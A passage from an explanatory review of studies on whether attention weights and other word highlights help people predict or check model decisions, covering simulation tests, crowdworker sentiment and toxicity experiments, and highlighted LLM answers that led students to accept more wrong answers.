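*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares attention weights in sentiment classification with readers' eye movements. With a window of four words, the overlap between the words the model attended to and those the readers focused on was about 50% in one dataset and 40% in another, higher than with random values.

Like the physician's ratings of snippets and the annotators' judgments of heatmaps, this is evidence that attention weights are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are useful. Readers who already look at the right words gain little from having them highlighted, and people also look longer at some words just because they are long or unusual.

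### Predicting what the model will do

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed that an explanation is good if it helps a student learn to imitate a teacher. Both can be models. The student trains on texts labeled with the teacher's predictions, and for some students each text also has highlights that mark the words an explanation method considers important. The score is the share of n new texts on which the student S gives the same answer as the teacher T:

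A(S, T) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. The student gets the new texts without highlights, because highlights could reveal the teacher's answers. For example, a method could highlight the start of every text the teacher labels positive and a later part of every text it labels negative. This "label code" would let the student copy the teacher's labels without learning anything about how the teacher chooses them.

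The teacher was a BERT model that classified IMDB reviews, and each method highlighted 10% of the words. The BERT student trained on 2,000 reviews and learned to match its attention weights to the highlights. The recurrent student, which has no attention, learned to predict the highlights as a second task. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher.

| Highlights from | BERT student | Recurrent student, 4,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 8,000 reviews |
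|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Label code | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Plain gradient | 92.4 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Layer conductance (a related method) | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention weights | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention ranked first for BERT students of two sizes, with both ways of learning from highlights, and first or close to first for recurrent students. The similarity between teacher and student could partly explain the BERT result, but the recurrent students still benefited even though they could not copy attention weights directly.

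Attention highlights raised the recurrent student's score by 7 points with 4,000 reviews, about two points more than the 4.7-point gain from random highlights. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a second task to learn, regardless of which words are highlighted.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the method on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and showed each worker 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlights. The workers then guessed the teacher's predictions for 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so workers could not succeed just by judging the sentiment correctly.

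The workers guessed correctly 69% of the time after studying attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten workers per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group that trained without highlights. Still, the results don't support the idea that people learn from attention highlights the way the student models did. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also notes this mismatch and argues that simulated users should receive the same information a person would see.

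A student's success may not carry over to other model-based tests either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares student training with a test in which a judge can use the explanation while predicting a language model's answer. For explanations that put importance scores into template sentences, the rankings from the two tests were weakly related or even opposite. An explanation can apparently help someone while they have it without teaching them how the model behaves.

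### Speed and accuracy of people's own decisions

In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019), highlights improved speed and accuracy. Crowdworkers judged the sentiment of 1,024 IMDB reviews, with nine workers per review. Each worker saw either plain text or text with three highlighted words. The model was a logistic regression on word counts, so the highlights did not come from attention. They came from either LIME or a simpler measure, the covariance between each word and the model's predictions.

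| Highlights | Correct answers | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 seconds |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 seconds |
| Covariance | 84.5% | 6.7 seconds |

The covariance highlights cut the time by a quarter. On a second task, sorting books into nine categories, they raised accuracy from 61.7% to 65.9% and saved about half a second.

Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and agreement in one measure, the information transfer rate:

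ITR = I(H, M) / t

I(H, M) is the mutual information between the workers' answers H and the model's predictions M, or how much information they share, in bits, and t is the average time per answer. A second rate uses the true labels in place of M. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a trust coefficient, which is above 1 when the workers' answers share more information with the model's predictions than with the true labels.

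For IMDB reviews, the coefficient was 0.71 without highlights and 1.22 with covariance highlights. The workers never saw the model's predictions, but words such as "fabulous" in a highlighted review made them easy to guess. The model was right about 87% of the time, so workers who followed those guesses would have become more accurate even if the highlights had not helped them judge the reviews.

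To avoid this problem, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, included many comments that their model misjudged, so that people could not gain by simply agreeing with it. The main highlights came from hard attention. One recurrent network selected words from the comment, and another made the prediction from those words alone.

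Each of the 480 crowdworkers, split into six groups of 80, judged 48 Wikipedia discussion comments. They predicted how many people would call each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges from "small minority" to "large majority". The correct range was based on the opinions of 54 other workers per comment. By this standard, the model was right only 37.5% of the time. In the table, a false negative is a toxic comment that a worker judged non-toxic, and a false positive is a non-toxic comment that a worker judged toxic.

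| What workers saw | Correct | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

The highlights did not improve accuracy, although the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Among workers who saw a prediction, the highlights cut the average time from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. But this only removed the delay that the prediction had caused, and workers with highlights were not significantly faster than those who saw just the comment.

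Highlights alone also led to significantly more false negatives and fewer false positives. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it often highlighted nothing, which gave workers no reason to look closely.

Another group saw the prediction with highlights from a list of toxic keywords instead of attention. They were correct 51.8% of the time and took 9.9 seconds per comment, much like the group with attention highlights, so attention had no clear advantage over a much simpler method.

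Highlighting can save time without improving accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier study in which automatic highlighting of relevant paragraphs helped people annotate privacy policies faster but not more accurately.

Explanations that add information may improve accuracy more than highlights do. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave content moderators written explanations of the social bias a post implied. In a study with more than 450 participants, expert-written explanations improved the detection of subtly toxic posts by 7.2%, and machine-written ones by 2.4%. A highlight can only point to words already in the text, so it helps least when the difficulty lies in what those words imply.

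### Source highlights in language model answers

Some language model systems highlight the parts of a question or document that support an answer. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted models such as GPT-4o to mark key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them. The model generates these highlights as text. They are not attention weights, and they may not show which facts produced the answer.

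The researchers asked 63 students to check whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student saw ten answers and had up to two minutes per question. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
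| Students right when the answer was correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students right when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The students were faster when they saw highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Individual scores varied widely, but the evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that highlights helped on correct answers. By a rough calculation that assumes two groups of equal size, the increase in wrong answers accepted is about 2.6 times its standard error. The gain in accuracy on correct answers is less than one standard error, so it could be chance.

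If both effects are real, the overall result depends on how often the model is right. With p for the share of correct answers, highlights raise the students' accuracy when

5.7p > 17.4(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 75%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the students' overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. Yet out of every 100 answers, they would accept 4.5 wrong ones instead of 2.8. Nguyen and colleagues likewise expect highlights to improve average accuracy in practice, since models are usually right. But an average is a poor guide if accepting a wrong answer costs far more than rejecting a correct one, as it may in medicine.

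### How a convincing highlight can make a decision worse

Highlights save time by letting people read less. This is harmless if the unread text would not have changed their decision. But when the model is wrong, the evidence against its answer is often in the text that isn't highlighted.

For example, suppose a model predicts diabetes because a discharge summary follows the template of a diabetes clinic. The patient doesn't have the disease, but the summary mentions that his mother takes insulin. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap might highlight "insulin", and a hurried physician would accept the diagnosis because the word seems to support it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the template's heading, which would look like a strange reason for a diagnosis, so the physician would be more likely to read the whole summary and find the mistake. The reviewers who trusted manipulated attention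 weights were misled in the same way, because the highlighted words gave them no reason for suspicion.

People may also use an explanation mainly to support a decision they have already made. Chaszczewicz cites a 2019 survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of participants shown an AI explanation with a hidden instruction, included to check whether they were reading, missed the instruction. Whenever participants missed it, the AI system had suggested the answer they had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. Someone who reads this way is unlikely to notice an unfaithful highlight.

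Faithful highlights can expose a bad reason for an answer, but people can still make such mistakes when using them. In the toxicity experiment, the predicting network received only the highlighted words, so the highlights correctly showed which words it had used. Workers still missed more toxic comments, probably because faithful highlights don't mark insults that the model overlooked.

None of these studies compared faithful highlights with equally convincing unfaithful ones, so the effect of unfaithfulness itself is still an inference. To measure it, researchers could show two groups the same answers, with a different kind of highlight for each group, and record how long people take and how many wrong answers they accept.
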